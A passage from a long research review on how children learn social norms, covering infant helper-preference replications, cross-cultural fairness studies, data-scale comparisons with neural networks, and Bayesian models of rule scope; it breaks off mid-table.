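People act on what they believe, so an observer who ignores a person's beliefs will often infer the wrong goal. Someone who opens an empty biscuit tin probably wants a biscuit, but an observer can infer this only by recognising that she thinks there are biscuits in it. Since the mid-2000s, several studies have suggested that infants take such mistaken beliefs into account, long before they learn to talk about beliefs at about age four.

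Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, tested whether toddlers judge helpers by their intentions, in three experiments with a total of 118 15-month-olds. A character wanted one of two toys in separate boxes, while two others looked on. The toys changed places while the character was away. When he came back, one onlooker opened the box that now held the toy he wanted, and the other opened the box where it had been. If neither onlooker had seen the switch, the one who opened the toy's original box was trying to help. The toddlers preferred that onlooker, even though her action had not helped.

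ManyBabies 2 tested a simpler ability, anticipating what an agent will do from what the agent knows. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, showed cartoons of hide-and-seek to 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and to 703 adults. The chaser only sometimes knew where the other character was hiding. As Zimmer (2025) explains in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, viewers who keep track of what the chaser knows should look ahead to the exit by the hiding place when it knows, and do so less or not at all when it does not.

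The adults behaved as predicted. The toddlers anticipated that the chaser would go after the other character, but they expected it to go to the right place in both conditions. Zimmer reports that they looked there even more when the chaser did not know. The researchers had not expected this, and Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the task failed to bring it out.

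This result is hard to reconcile with Woo's. Woo's toddlers were younger and seemed to manage a harder task, judging a helper by a false belief. The measures differ, since choosing between two characters gives a child more time than predicting the next movement. But the ManyBabies result makes it risky to assume that toddlers generally consider what people know when interpreting their actions.

### Infants and neural networks on the same displays

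If infants bring assumptions about goals to what they see, a neural network without those assumptions might generalise differently from the same evidence. To test this, researchers built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of short animations in which simple shapes move around a grid towards objects and past barriers. Each test first shows how an agent behaves, then shows one outcome that fits that behaviour and one that doesn't. Researchers can treat longer looking in infants and larger prediction errors in models as signs of surprise.

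*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Gala Stojnić and colleagues, 2023) compared what 11-month-olds and neural networks expected of animated agents. The infants expected agents to pursue objects rather than places, and to move efficiently towards them. The neural networks, trained on many similar animations, did not reproduce these expectations.

Later models did better. In 2022, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a Bayesian model that used inverse planning, with priors about agents' goals and dispositions, and scored almost perfectly on most of the tasks. In 2024, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues presented a neural network that beat earlier models on three of the five tasks. It combined a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a network that represents the scene as objects and the relations between them.

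So the early failure did not show that neural networks cannot learn such expectations. It is also weak evidence about scale, because those networks had seen only animated shapes, while the infants had spent 11 months among people. The Bayesian model shows that designed priors are enough for these tasks, but not that they are necessary. Bortoletto's network had some useful structure built in, so its success does not show whether a general-purpose network would learn these expectations with enough data.

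### Do infants prefer those who help?

To learn what people approve of, an infant needs more than the ability to infer goals. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that infants judge people's conduct, at least in a simple way. In their puppet show, a climber tried and failed to get up a steep hill. One character then pushed it up from below and another pushed it down. When an experimenter held out the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

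Other studies found the same preference when one puppet helped another open a box or returned a ball the other had dropped. Infants also preferred characters who tried and failed to help over those who tried and failed to hinder, and characters who acted against a previous hinderer over those who helped it. Some researchers concluded that people have an innate moral core. But choosing the helper alone shows only a preference. An infant may like helpers without expecting others to like them or thinking that people ought to help.

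Critics suggested that infants may simply have liked whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing at the top of the hill. Hamlin (2015) separated the bouncing from social cues in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* and found that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

Two other labs found no significant preference for the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated the box version, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had originally chosen the helper. They followed the published method the first time and used detailed advice from Hamlin the second time. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used Woo and Hamlin's animations of the hill, and began the main experiment only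 after Hamlin had watched recordings of their pilot sessions and approved the procedure.

ManyBabies 4, in which Hamlin took part, then tested the hill scenario on a much larger scale. Lucca and colleagues (2025) report the results from 37 labs on five continents in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. The study also included a version in which the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, to see whether any preference depended on helping. In that version, 55.85% of infants chose the character that pushed the object up, which did not differ significantly from chance or from the share who chose the helper in the social version.

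However, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin reported a clear preference for helpers in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (July 2026). Infants at home watched films over a video call of a bear who lost its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back, and another always took it away. The infants then saw both rabbits side by side for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked, "Who do you like?"

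| Experiment | Scenario and measure | Infants analysed | Preference for the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007 | Hill, reaching | 28, aged 6 or 10 months | 26 of 28 |
| Salvadori and colleagues, first attempt | Box, reaching | 24, aged 9 months | 15 of 24 |
| Salvadori and colleagues, second attempt | Box, reaching | 24, aged 9 months | 12 of 24 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | Hill, reaching | 32, aged 14 to 16 months | 16 of 32 |
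| Lucca and colleagues | Hill, reaching | 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, across both versions | 49.34% in the social version |
| Woo and colleagues, 2026 | Ball, looking | 24, aged 11 months | 22 of 24 |

The ManyBabies result is strong evidence against a preference nearly as large as the one reported in 2007, at least for infants of this age who see the hill scene and are asked to reach for a character. It is weaker evidence against smaller preferences or preferences in other situations. The labs also had to exclude nearly half of the infants they tested, leaving 567 of 1,018.

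Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. An earlier meta-analysis had found larger effects with the ball than with the hill or the box. Looking may also be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. And ManyBabies tested infants soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when they may have been wary of an unfamiliar experimenter. But the pandemic cannot explain the earlier failures, since Salvadori and colleagues published in 2015 and Schlingloff and colleagues collected their data in 2018.

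The effect may also depend on who runs the study. Schlingloff and colleagues note that the meta-analysis, by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian, found an overall preference for helpers but larger effects in work by Hamlin and her collaborators than in work by independent labs. Margoni and Surian also warned that researchers may have left negative results unpublished. The 2026 study comes from Hamlin's group. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and the experimenter did not know which rabbit was the helper, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result. But the sample was small, and the sources that describe this debate include no replication by an independent lab.

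### One exception in five

The same paper contains two further experiments that matter more for learning from a few examples. People who usually help sometimes don't, so Woo and colleagues showed 48 infants one rabbit that acted one way four times and the opposite way on the fifth, and another that behaved consistently. By one measure, the infants still looked longer at the more helpful rabbit (12.0 seconds against 9.6). But they gave it only 54% of their looking time, which was not significantly above half, compared with 61% when both rabbits were consistent. When the exception came first instead of last, about half the infants (35 of 69) looked longer at the more helpful rabbit.

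The researchers suggest that the infants in the first of these experiments may not have noticed the exception, because they did not look significantly longer when it happened. But then their weaker preference would be puzzling, because they would in effect have seen one rabbit always help and the other always hinder, just like the infants who showed a strong preference. Perhaps they did notice the exception without looking longer. A change in the procedure could also explain the difference, since each rabbit now finished all its turns before the other began. Or the strong preference in the original group of 24 may have been partly luck.

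Children past toddlerhood can also struggle with mixed evidence. Woo and colleagues cite a study by Yucel and colleagues in which children of four, six and eight all preferred a person who was always kind over one who was always unkind. Only the older children reliably distinguished a person who was sometimes kind and sometimes unkind from the other two. People often break norms, so a learner who can use only consistent examples will have trouble learning them.

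### Expecting equal shares

Researchers have studied fairness in infancy in two main ways. Some test whether infants prefer a person who shares equally, using the same method they use to test for a preference for helpers. Others show infants a division of goods and measure whether they look longer when it is unequal, on the assumption that infants look longer at what they did not expect.

In 2011, Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville showed 15-month-olds an adult who divided crackers or milk between two people. The infants looked longer when one person got more, but they might have found an unequal display more interesting to look at. Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack tested this explanation in a 2012 study with 19-month-olds. These infants looked longer at unequal shares when the recipients were lively toy giraffes but not when the giraffes were inanimate, which makes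 a visual explanation less likely.

Woo and colleagues list studies in which infants preferred fair distributors, including work by Alessandra Geraci and Luca Surian with infants as young as four months. None of the first four ManyBabies projects tested fairness, however, and these findings may not hold up. Positive results from several different situations also seemed to support an infant preference for helpers, until larger and more independent studies found much less evidence for it.

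Even if the findings hold up, infants could expect equal shares without understanding equal sharing as a norm. Infants who have mostly seen people divide food evenly would be surprised by an uneven division in the same way as by a ball rolling uphill. To show that infants understand a norm, researchers would need evidence that they expect someone to object when it is broken. Researchers also can't tell from an infant's expectation how the child will share later, which varies between societies.

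### Approval for acting like the others

Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, tested whether 11-month-olds expect a group to approve of someone who acts as its members do and to disapprove of someone who does not. They used arbitrary actions so that infants could not judge the actions by whether they helped or hurt anybody.

In one of their animated stories, a character knocked two balls together. A second did the same and joined the first, who greeted it with a happy face and a cheerful "hey". A third character then either knocked the balls together too or threw them in the air, and the pair either welcomed it or made an angry noise and turned away. In two of the four combinations, the pair responded as one would expect if the group upheld a norm, welcoming a newcomer who copied them or rejecting one who acted differently. In the other two, they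 rejected the one who copied them or welcomed the one who acted differently.

The researchers measured the infants' pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort. The pupils widened more when the pair rejected a newcomer who had copied them or welcomed one who had not (p = 0.019, a medium to large effect). Neither the angry reaction nor the different action had an effect of its own, so the infants were responding to the combination of action and reaction, not just to the first angry face or a new action.

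Of these infant studies, this one comes closest to a norm as defined at the start, because it includes other people's reactions. But the researchers had predicted that infants would also look longer at the unexpected reactions, and looking times showed no such effect. Only about 30 infants contributed to each analysis. The films had also just shown one character copy another and receive a warm welcome, so the infants may have learned within seconds that copying leads to a welcome, without any earlier idea of norms.

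Köster and Hepach tried to rule out the simpler explanation that infants link any consistent event with approval. In a separate set of scenes, objects moved by themselves, either consistently or not, and two characters reacted happily or angrily. The infants' pupils showed no effect, which suggests that this explanation is wrong. But each infant saw only one scene of each kind, and fewer infants completed these scenes, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

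Köster and Hepach discuss the objection that the infants may have had only a descriptive expectation, that groups welcome those who act alike. An infant could have this expectation without thinking that anybody ought to conform. Köster and Hepach favour the view that the infants showed an early, implicit understanding of norms, but without further evidence the descriptive reading fits just as well. Such an expectation would still be useful to a learner, because someone who expects groups to penalise non-conformity knows which reactions to look out for.

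### A famous result on rules that did not repeat

ManyBabies 3 tested one of the best-known claims that infants form general rules from brief experience, though the rules were not social. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played two minutes of three-syllable sequences to seven-month-olds. Some heard the pattern ABB, as in "ga ti ti", and others heard ABA, as in "ga ti ga". The researchers then played sequences made from new syllables. On average, infants listened 40% longer to the pattern they had not heard before, and 15 of 16 showed this difference. Since the syllables were new, the infants seemed to have learned the abstract pattern.

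The experiment, whose finding textbooks still cite, played a part in an older dispute about neural networks. Marcus argued that certain simple networks could not learn such patterns because they could not represent a variable standing for any syllable. If seven-month-old infants could learn them, they had an ability that those networks lacked.

Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, repeated the experiment with new syllables in 30 labs. They tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months and included 650 in the analysis. The infants listened about equally long to both patterns, and there was strong statistical evidence of no difference. Age, exposure to several languages and how attention was measured made no significant difference either. In separate analyses, 30 of the 31 samples showed no evidence of learning.

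The study was large enough to find even a small effect. In simulations before the study, Visser and colleagues found that a sample of 400 infants would detect an effect of only 0.1 standard deviations more than 90% of the time. The first experiment in 1999 had an effect of 1.13 standard deviations, and a later meta-analysis of 91 studies put the average at 0.25.

The result removes a well-known piece of evidence that infants can readily form abstract rules. It does not show that they learn social norms without that ability, since meaningless syllables give an infant little reason to care about the pattern. When people act, their goals and reactions might help a child see what matters.

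### What a null result can show

Looking times need careful interpretation, so these failures don't necessarily mean that infants know very little about people. An infant may look longer at an event because it is surprising, interesting, confusing or pleasant. Infants who look equally long at two events may not have noticed the difference, or may have noticed it and found both events equally worth watching.

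Averages can also hide learning because infants who have seen something repeatedly sometimes prefer what is familiar and sometimes what is new. If a whole group had learned a pattern, but half wanted to hear it again and half wanted something else, the average difference could be zero. The studies in the meta-analysis of syllable patterns did range from strong preferences for the new pattern to strong preferences for the familiar one. To explain the ManyBabies 3 result, however, the two preferences would have had to cancel out in almost every lab, and at every age from 5 to 12 months. That seems unlikely, although the group averages cannot rule it out.

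A null result is also stronger evidence when the same methods can detect other effects. ManyBabies 1 used looking times in 67 labs and confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies to ordinary adult speech. But a method that works for speech may still be poor at detecting an expectation about goals or approval. McMillan and colleagues say that larger samples make group averages more precise without improving how well the measure captures what an individual infant knows.

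The strength of the evidence for "no effect" varies too. A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small, as with the looking times in Köster and Hepach's experiment. To claim that an effect is absent or tiny, researchers need to compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. Schlingloff and colleagues made this comparison with 32 infants, and their data favoured no preference for helpers by about 4.6 to 1. Visser and colleagues tested 20 times as many infants and could draw a much firmer conclusion about syllables.

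None of this tests the preschool findings directly. The ManyBabies studies tested children under two and a half and measured looking or reaching, while the protest experiments mostly tested three-year-olds and counted their objections. A child could show no preference for helpers at ten months and still treat an adult's action as a rule at three, because in between the child could have learned that people often care how things are done. And even a robust preference at ten months would not have shown that a protesting three-year-old had a norm in mind.

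The infant results bear on where the preschoolers' bias might come from. If infants reliably judged conduct or linked conformity with approval in their first months, an evolved bias would be more plausible. That evidence is now weak or in doubt, which leaves more room for Heyes's view that children acquire the bias from experience. But the failed replications do not establish her view, because an inborn trait can appear late, as teeth do.

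They are also a reason to repeat the protest experiments on a similar scale. Visser and colleagues note that meta-analyses generally report larger effects than multi-lab studies with methods fixed in advance. The preschool evidence comes mostly from small samples and a closely connected group of researchers, as the evidence on helpers once did. A useful first target would be the 2011 comparison between an adult who seemed to know the objects and one who seemed to be improvising. It found a large effect, and every child saw the same action, so if the result did not replicate, it would be hard to explain the failure by saying the children had not understood what they saw.

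## Field studies of fairness and of the experience behind the few examples

The preschool experiments recruited mainly from a few European cities, so they cannot show whether children elsewhere learn other norms from the people around them. Fairness is a good test because adults' standards differ so much between societies. In the Dictator Game, a player receives money or goods and decides how much, if any, to give to an anonymous person who has no say. *How to become good*, by Silk and House, describes a study in which a team led by Joseph Henrich ran this game in 15 small-scale societies. People tended to give more in societies that were larger and more involved in markets, where cooperation with strangers is probably common. If children learn such standards locally, their behaviour should diverge between societies as they grow up.

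### Refusing an unequal share

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children in each pair sat facing each other, and an experimenter put small treats on a tray for each of them. One child decided for both. Pulling a green handle tipped the trays outwards, so each child got their treats. Pulling a red handle dropped all the treats into a bowl in the middle, and neither child got any.

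Each decider had 16 turns, and on half of them each tray held one treat. On the other half, some deciders were offered one treat while the other child would get four, and the rest were offered four while the other child would get one. A decider who refused always gave up at least one treat. If a child refused unequal offers more often than equal ones, the researchers concluded that the child minded the inequality.

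In all seven countries, children came to refuse offers that gave the other child more. They did so by age four to six in the United States and Canada, but not until ten in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to refuse offers that gave themselves more, and this happened several years later. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, found something similar in Finland, where five-year-olds and children aged six to eight preferred throwing a resource away to keeping an unfair advantage.

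A child can object to getting less without having any norm in mind. When a child refuses one treat so that a peer won't get four, both get nothing, and Blake and colleagues suggest that the child may be trying to keep up with a rival. They speculate that the Mexican children were slower to refuse because they came from a close-knit Maya village where children compete less. Rivalry doesn't explain why a child would give up four treats because a peer is getting only one, so this kind of refusal is better evidence of a fairness standard. It also varied most between societies. The Ugandan result may not be an exception to a Western pattern, because the schools there had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers.

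But refusing an advantage in this game also means wasting five treats. Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, tested 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador, who live by hunting and growing food. They also asked 163 other children and 86 adults from the same communities what people ought to do. According to Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development*, Shuar children focused on getting the most out of the sweets and wasting none, which matched their community's view of what was right. So a child who accepts the larger share may be following a norm against waste, which a researcher who looks only for equality would miss.

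### Growing into the local standard

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) compared children with adults from their own society. In a simplified Dictator Game, 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults chose between keeping two rewards and keeping one while giving the other to an absent, anonymous peer. The eight societies ranged from urban communities, such as those in Berlin and Phoenix, to Hadza foragers in Tanzania.

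Each player first watched a video of a local adult talking about the two options. All the adults and some of the children heard that both were OK. In six of the societies, other children heard either that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, or the reverse. After the adults had chosen, the researchers also showed them both one-sided videos and asked which was more correct, except among the Hadza.

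About 54% of the adults in Phoenix shared, compared with 20% of the Shuar and the Hadza. Adults who judged the generous video more correct had about five times the odds of having shared. Whatever their own view, adults were more likely to share in societies where more people endorsed generosity. This is consistent with people following social norms as well as their personal convictions, but with only seven societies to compare, something else about those places could be responsible.

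Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about eight, and did so reliably from about ten. But in Pune, India, and on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, older children shared less than adults did. Adults in both places were split roughly evenly in what they chose and in what they thought correct, so children there may have had no clear standard to learn.

The videos also had a large effect. Compared with hearing that both options were OK, hearing that sharing was right multiplied children's odds of sharing by about four, and hearing that it was wrong cut those odds to little more than a third. The videos had an effect by age four in Berlin and Phoenix, but the effect became reliable only at around six to eight in the other four societies. The effect of the generous video grew somewhat with age, while that of the selfish video did not.

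House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop the same psychology for responding to norms, and that societies differ because their norms differ. Their main evidence for the first claim is that a statistical model in which responsiveness developed the same way in all six societies fitted better than one that let it differ. But the advantage was modest, and each society contributed only 58 to 176 children, spread over three videos and many ages, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. The researchers also suggest that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix may just have taken the video as telling them what adults wanted them to do.

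Even if a response were universal, it could still be learned. The results fit an innate mechanism for learning norms, but they also fit Heyes's rival account, since adults everywhere tell children what is right and show approval when children do it.

*Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) describes an experiment with 603 children in six societies. The children began to punish other people's selfishness in middle childhood, and this behavior developed similarly across the societies. In the five societies that Amir and colleagues studied, children and adults largely agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes.

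| Behaviour or judgement | How it varied between societies |
|---|---|
| Refusing to get less than a peer | Appeared in all seven, but at different ages |
| Refusing to get more than a peer | Appeared in three of seven |
| Giving up a reward for an absent peer | Varied widely among adults, and children came to match them |
| Doing what a local adult calls right | Appeared in all six |
| Forgiving accidents | Endorsed in all five |

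Someone who moved from one of these places to another would therefore have some correct expectations, such as that people will resent being given less. But she would need local evidence to know whether she should turn down the larger share.

### Endorsing a norm before following it

The children in these studies were slow to share as local adults did, but they may have learned earlier what was expected. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) measured sharing and knowledge of the norm separately in 102 children aged three to eight at a museum in Boston. Each child received four scented stickers. Some chose how many, if any, to give to another child who would visit later, and then said how many another child in their place should give. Others only said how many they themselves should give. In a second study, 59 more children predicted how many they themselves would give.

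| Age | Gave | Said they should give | Predicted they would give | Said another child should give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 2.40 |
| 5–6 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.35 |
| 7–8 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.90 |

Children of every age said they should give about half, but only the oldest group came close to doing so. Among the three- and four-year-olds, 70% gave less than they said another child should, compared with 24% of the seven- and eight-year-olds.

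The study counts against several explanations. Young children weren't exempting themselves from the rule, because they said it applied to them too. They didn't expect others to be stingy either. Three- and four-year-olds guessed that another child had left them an average of 2.82 of the four stickers, though this may have been wishful thinking. They also didn't seem to plan to share and then give in to temptation, because they correctly predicted that they would keep most of the stickers. Once the researchers allowed for age, children who did better on a test of self-control (saying "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon) shared no more than others.

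Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm by three but give it more weight as they grow up. When explaining what they gave, young children mostly talked about what they wanted, as in "It's my favorite color", and the oldest mostly talked about fairness or kindness. But children may make up such explanations afterwards to fit what they did. The youngest group was also very small, with only 11 three- and four-year-olds who had the chance to share. And keeping the stickers required no action, so self-control might have mattered more in a task where children had to hold back from grabbing.

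The size of the gap matters for interpreting the protest experiments. A three-year-old who tells a puppet how a game must be played gives up almost nothing by enforcing the rule. Sharing equally means giving up two stickers, and most children of that age don't do it. The pattern isn't limited to sharing or to Boston. In Amir and colleagues' study, children often knew that honesty was right before they were consistently honest. Children can therefore know a norm for several years without consistently following it, even under pressure from adults. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, a review of research on children and apes, notes that adults press children intensively to share from the time they enter preschool.

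### A tour of Neighborhood X

By middle childhood, children can adapt their behaviour to a place they have just encountered. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) tested this in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* with 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area, who took part online at home.

The children first rated how many people in their neighbourhood would do each of five things: recycle, help an elderly neighbour with her groceries, litter, keep a library book forever, and keep a parcel meant for another household. They then divided 13 quarters between themselves and an unnamed child who lived nearby.

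The children next watched a slideshow about "Neighborhood X", a place near Boston that the researchers said they had been observing. Each child saw one of two 11-scene versions with the same actors and settings. In the pleasant version, a woman returned money that someone had dropped, a man cleaned up after his dog, and a girl waited her turn for the slide. In the unpleasant one, the woman pocketed the money, the man left the mess, and the girl jumped the queue. The children then answered the same questions about Neighborhood X and divided another 13 quarters with a child who lived there.

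Children who had seen the unpleasant version thought that about half the residents would do the bad things on the list and that only a minority would do the good ones. Those who had seen the pleasant version rated Neighborhood X slightly better than their own. The groups still differed sharply when the researchers looked only at the items about recycling, groceries and parcels, which the slideshow had not covered.

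The children also changed what they gave, although no scene had shown anyone dividing money. They gave the child in Neighborhood X a median of 5 quarters after the unpleasant version and 6 after the pleasant one. The odds of giving less were about 3.4 times as high after the unpleasant version. The more a child's opinion of Neighborhood X differed from their opinion of home, the more their giving changed, and this difference in opinion accounted for 17% of the variation in that change. The unpleasant slides made children sadder, but sadness no longer predicted giving once the researchers controlled for the children's opinion of the residents.

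Finally, the children could help the researchers by putting words into code, doing as many as they liked up to 20. Those who thought well of their own neighbourhood coded more words, but which slideshow they had seen made no clear difference. Schroeder and colleagues take the lack of a clear slideshow effect as a sign that the children had adjusted only to Neighborhood X. This is fairly weak evidence, because coding words for a researcher differs from giving money to a child in more ways than where the recipient lives. The slideshow might have changed how the children treated children elsewhere without affecting how much they helped an adult.

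The researchers' "descriptive norms" are what this report calls regularities, because the questions were about what people would do. The children's own views on whether each act was OK did not change. So the experiment shows that children infer how people in a place usually behave and act accordingly, but not that they thought residents demanded this of one another. A child who expects litter and stolen parcels may conclude that nobody there enforces anything, so keeping more of the money is safe. The children may also have wanted to punish the residents or seen them as outsiders, possibilities that Schroeder and colleagues discuss but cannot rule out.

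They also found a change in only one direction. The pleasant slideshow didn't make children more generous than they had been at home, perhaps because 72 of the 99 had already given at least six quarters there. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments by Westhoff and colleagues in which children became less generous around ungenerous people, but only teenagers and adults readily became more generous around generous people. The slideshow study's sample was also narrow, consisting mostly of white children from well-off homes in pleasant neighbourhoods.

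To generalize from dog mess to parcels, the children must have assumed that people who do one inconsiderate thing will probably do others. This strong inductive bias let them infer a lot from 11 scenes. But they had lived among neighbours for about ten years and had ample time to learn it.

### How much a three-year-old has already seen

The three-year-olds in the protest experiments had also had about 12,000 waking hours in which to learn, assuming that a child sleeps 13 hours a day on average (3 years × 365 days × 11 waking hours).

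The number of words is less certain because families differ. In a study published in 1995, Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families for an hour a month. Parents on welfare spoke about 600 words an hour to their children on average, and professional parents about 2,150. At these rates, children would hear about 7 million and 26 million words in 12,000 hours. The true figures could be higher, because children also overhear speech that isn't meant for them, or lower, because parents may talk more than usual with a researcher in the room.

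A language model trained on 10 trillion words has had roughly 400,000 to 1.4 million times as much language as a three-year-old. But this comparison leaves out most of what a child has to go on. A child at a dinner party sees who reaches for the last potato and how everyone looks at him, details that someone writing about the party may not mention.

General rules seem to make up little of what children hear about right and wrong. Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), in *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, found that the two children they studied took an active part in moral talk and mostly discussed how other people behaved. The conversations served mainly to give or ask for reasons, express feelings, and approve or disapprove. Similarly, 14 other children, recorded at ages two to five, often called people or their behaviour good or bad, less often pointed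 out a rule or standard, and did not use the words "right" and "wrong".

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that parents tell children the rules, since it would be cruel to let them find out only by being punished. Parents can easily do both at once, for example by saying "We don't hit" in an angry voice. A child may also recognise a prohibition without understanding the sentence. Adults who watched silent videos of parents talking to their children could tell when a parent was using "no" or "not" to forbid something, but struggled to recognise other uses, such as denying that something is true.

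Prohibitions could add up to a lot of evidence. Suppose that between her first and third birthdays, a child is awake for about 12 hours a day and an adult stops or corrects her twice an hour (the rate is invented). That makes 2 × 365 × 12 × 2, or about 17,500, occasions on which an adult has shown her that there is a right way to do something. Even at a tenth of that rate, there would be about 1,750. Either number would be enough for her to form a general expectation that adults care how things are done. This weakens any argument that infers an innate assumption about rules from the small number of examples in an experiment.

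### Networks trained on a child's share of data

If experience on this scale is enough, a general-purpose network might learn from it too. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The larger limit is several times what a three-year-old has heard and closer to what an older child has heard. The best entries have learned a good deal of English grammar. The 2024 round added a test of basic knowledge about the world, including how people relate to one another, and most entries did little better than chance on it.

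Other researchers use video from cameras that children wear on their heads. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one child's recordings, made between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the speech in them. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking life over that period. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no built-in assumptions specific to word learning, such as the bias towards whole objects.

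This gives some support to the "scale alone" view for nouns, because a network can learn some of what a child learns from a small part of the same experience. But matching "ball" to a picture of a ball requires only that the word and the object often appear together. A norm depends partly on what happens when someone breaks it, which may be rare in the recordings, and on what people would have done otherwise, which a camera cannot record.

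Neither line of work tests for anything like the preschoolers' response to a single action. A suitable test would show a network trained on head-camera video an adult using a new object in a deliberate way, then a second person using it differently. It would then measure whether the network predicts that someone will object. If it did, that would show that a child's experience can produce the bias without a built-in assumption about norms. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because even a few hundred hours of video omit most of what a three-year-old has seen.

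## Computational models of the biases behind children's generalisations

A child who corrects a puppet has generalised from what an adult did, but the correction doesn't show which assumptions the child made. To investigate these assumptions, cognitive scientists express a possible bias as a mathematical model, work out what a learner with that bias would infer from the evidence in an experiment, and compare this with what people infer. Most of these models are Bayesian. Some concern whom a social rule covers or what exactly it forbids, and others concern how a learner can tell that there is a rule at all.

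### The size principle

Many rules apply to only some people. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) gives the example that only cashiers may take money from the till. Adults rarely spell out such limits to children. A child may hear that one person has broken a rule, and later that another has, but nobody lists all the people who could have done the same thing without breaking it.

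The size principle could explain how children infer the limits anyway. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a game. A friend owns dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one out of sight and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below six. Any of her dice could have produced these rolls, but with a ten-sided die it would be odd never to see a seven or a nine.

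To put a number on this, suppose that a hypothesis h allows a certain number of possible examples, size(h), and that each is equally likely to turn up. The probability of any one of them is then 1/size(h), and the probability of n independent examples, D, is

P(D | h) = (1 / size(h))^n

If a narrow and a broad hypothesis both allow everything the learner has seen, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

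P(narrow | D) / P(broad | D) = [P(narrow) / P(broad)] × [size(broad) / size(narrow)]^n

Each new example multiplies the odds by the same factor. For the six-sided die against the ten-sided one, the factor is 10/6. If the friend was equally likely to pick either die, 12 rolls make the six-sided die about 459 times as likely as the ten-sided one.

The principle holds only if the hypothesis determines which examples the learner sees. When Mei watched guests take off their shoes at the door, her odds stayed at three to one in favour of a rule for everyone over a rule for guests only, because she was watching whoever arrived. Suppose she instead goes to a crowded party where everyone has kept their shoes on, and the host points out four people who are breaking the house rule. All four are guests, although guests make up only a fifth of the party. If the rule covered everyone and the host picked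 offenders at random, the chance of picking four guests would be (1/5)^4, or 1 in 625, whereas if it covered only guests, all four would be certain to be guests. Mei's odds would therefore shift to about 208 to 1 in favour of the rule for guests only.

### Four offenders on an island

Partington and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. They told 480 adults about an island where two kinds of creature live, Hibbles and Glerks. In one version, there were 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. The adults then watched a video in which four Glerks with ribbons were each singled out with the words "This is against the rule." They judged whether other creatures, including a Hibble with a ribbon, were also breaking the rule. In other versions, the offenders' group made up 50%, 80% or all of the population. The researchers also ran the 20% and 80% versions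 with 120 children aged five to eight over video calls.

Ribbons were equally common in both groups, so only the choice of offenders suggested that the rule might apply to only one group. When that group was 20% of the island, the four examples favoured the narrow rule by 5^4, or 625 to 1. When it was 80%, they favoured it by only 1.25^4, or about 2.4 to 1. A learner with no initial preference should therefore assign a probability of about 0.2% to a rule for everyone in the first case and 29% in the second.

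People extended the rule to the other group far more often than that. The last column of the table shows the prior odds in favour of a rule for everyone that a Bayesian learner would need to end up with a probability equal to the observed share. For example, the share for adults in the 20% version was 28%, or odds of 28 to 72, and multiplying these by 625 gives prior odds of 243 to 1.

| Learners | Offenders' group as a share of the island | Judgments that extended the rule to the other group | Odds from the examples for the narrow rule | Prior odds needed for the broad rule |
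|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 20% | 28% | 625 to 1 | 243 to 1 |
| Adults | 50% | 39% | 16 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
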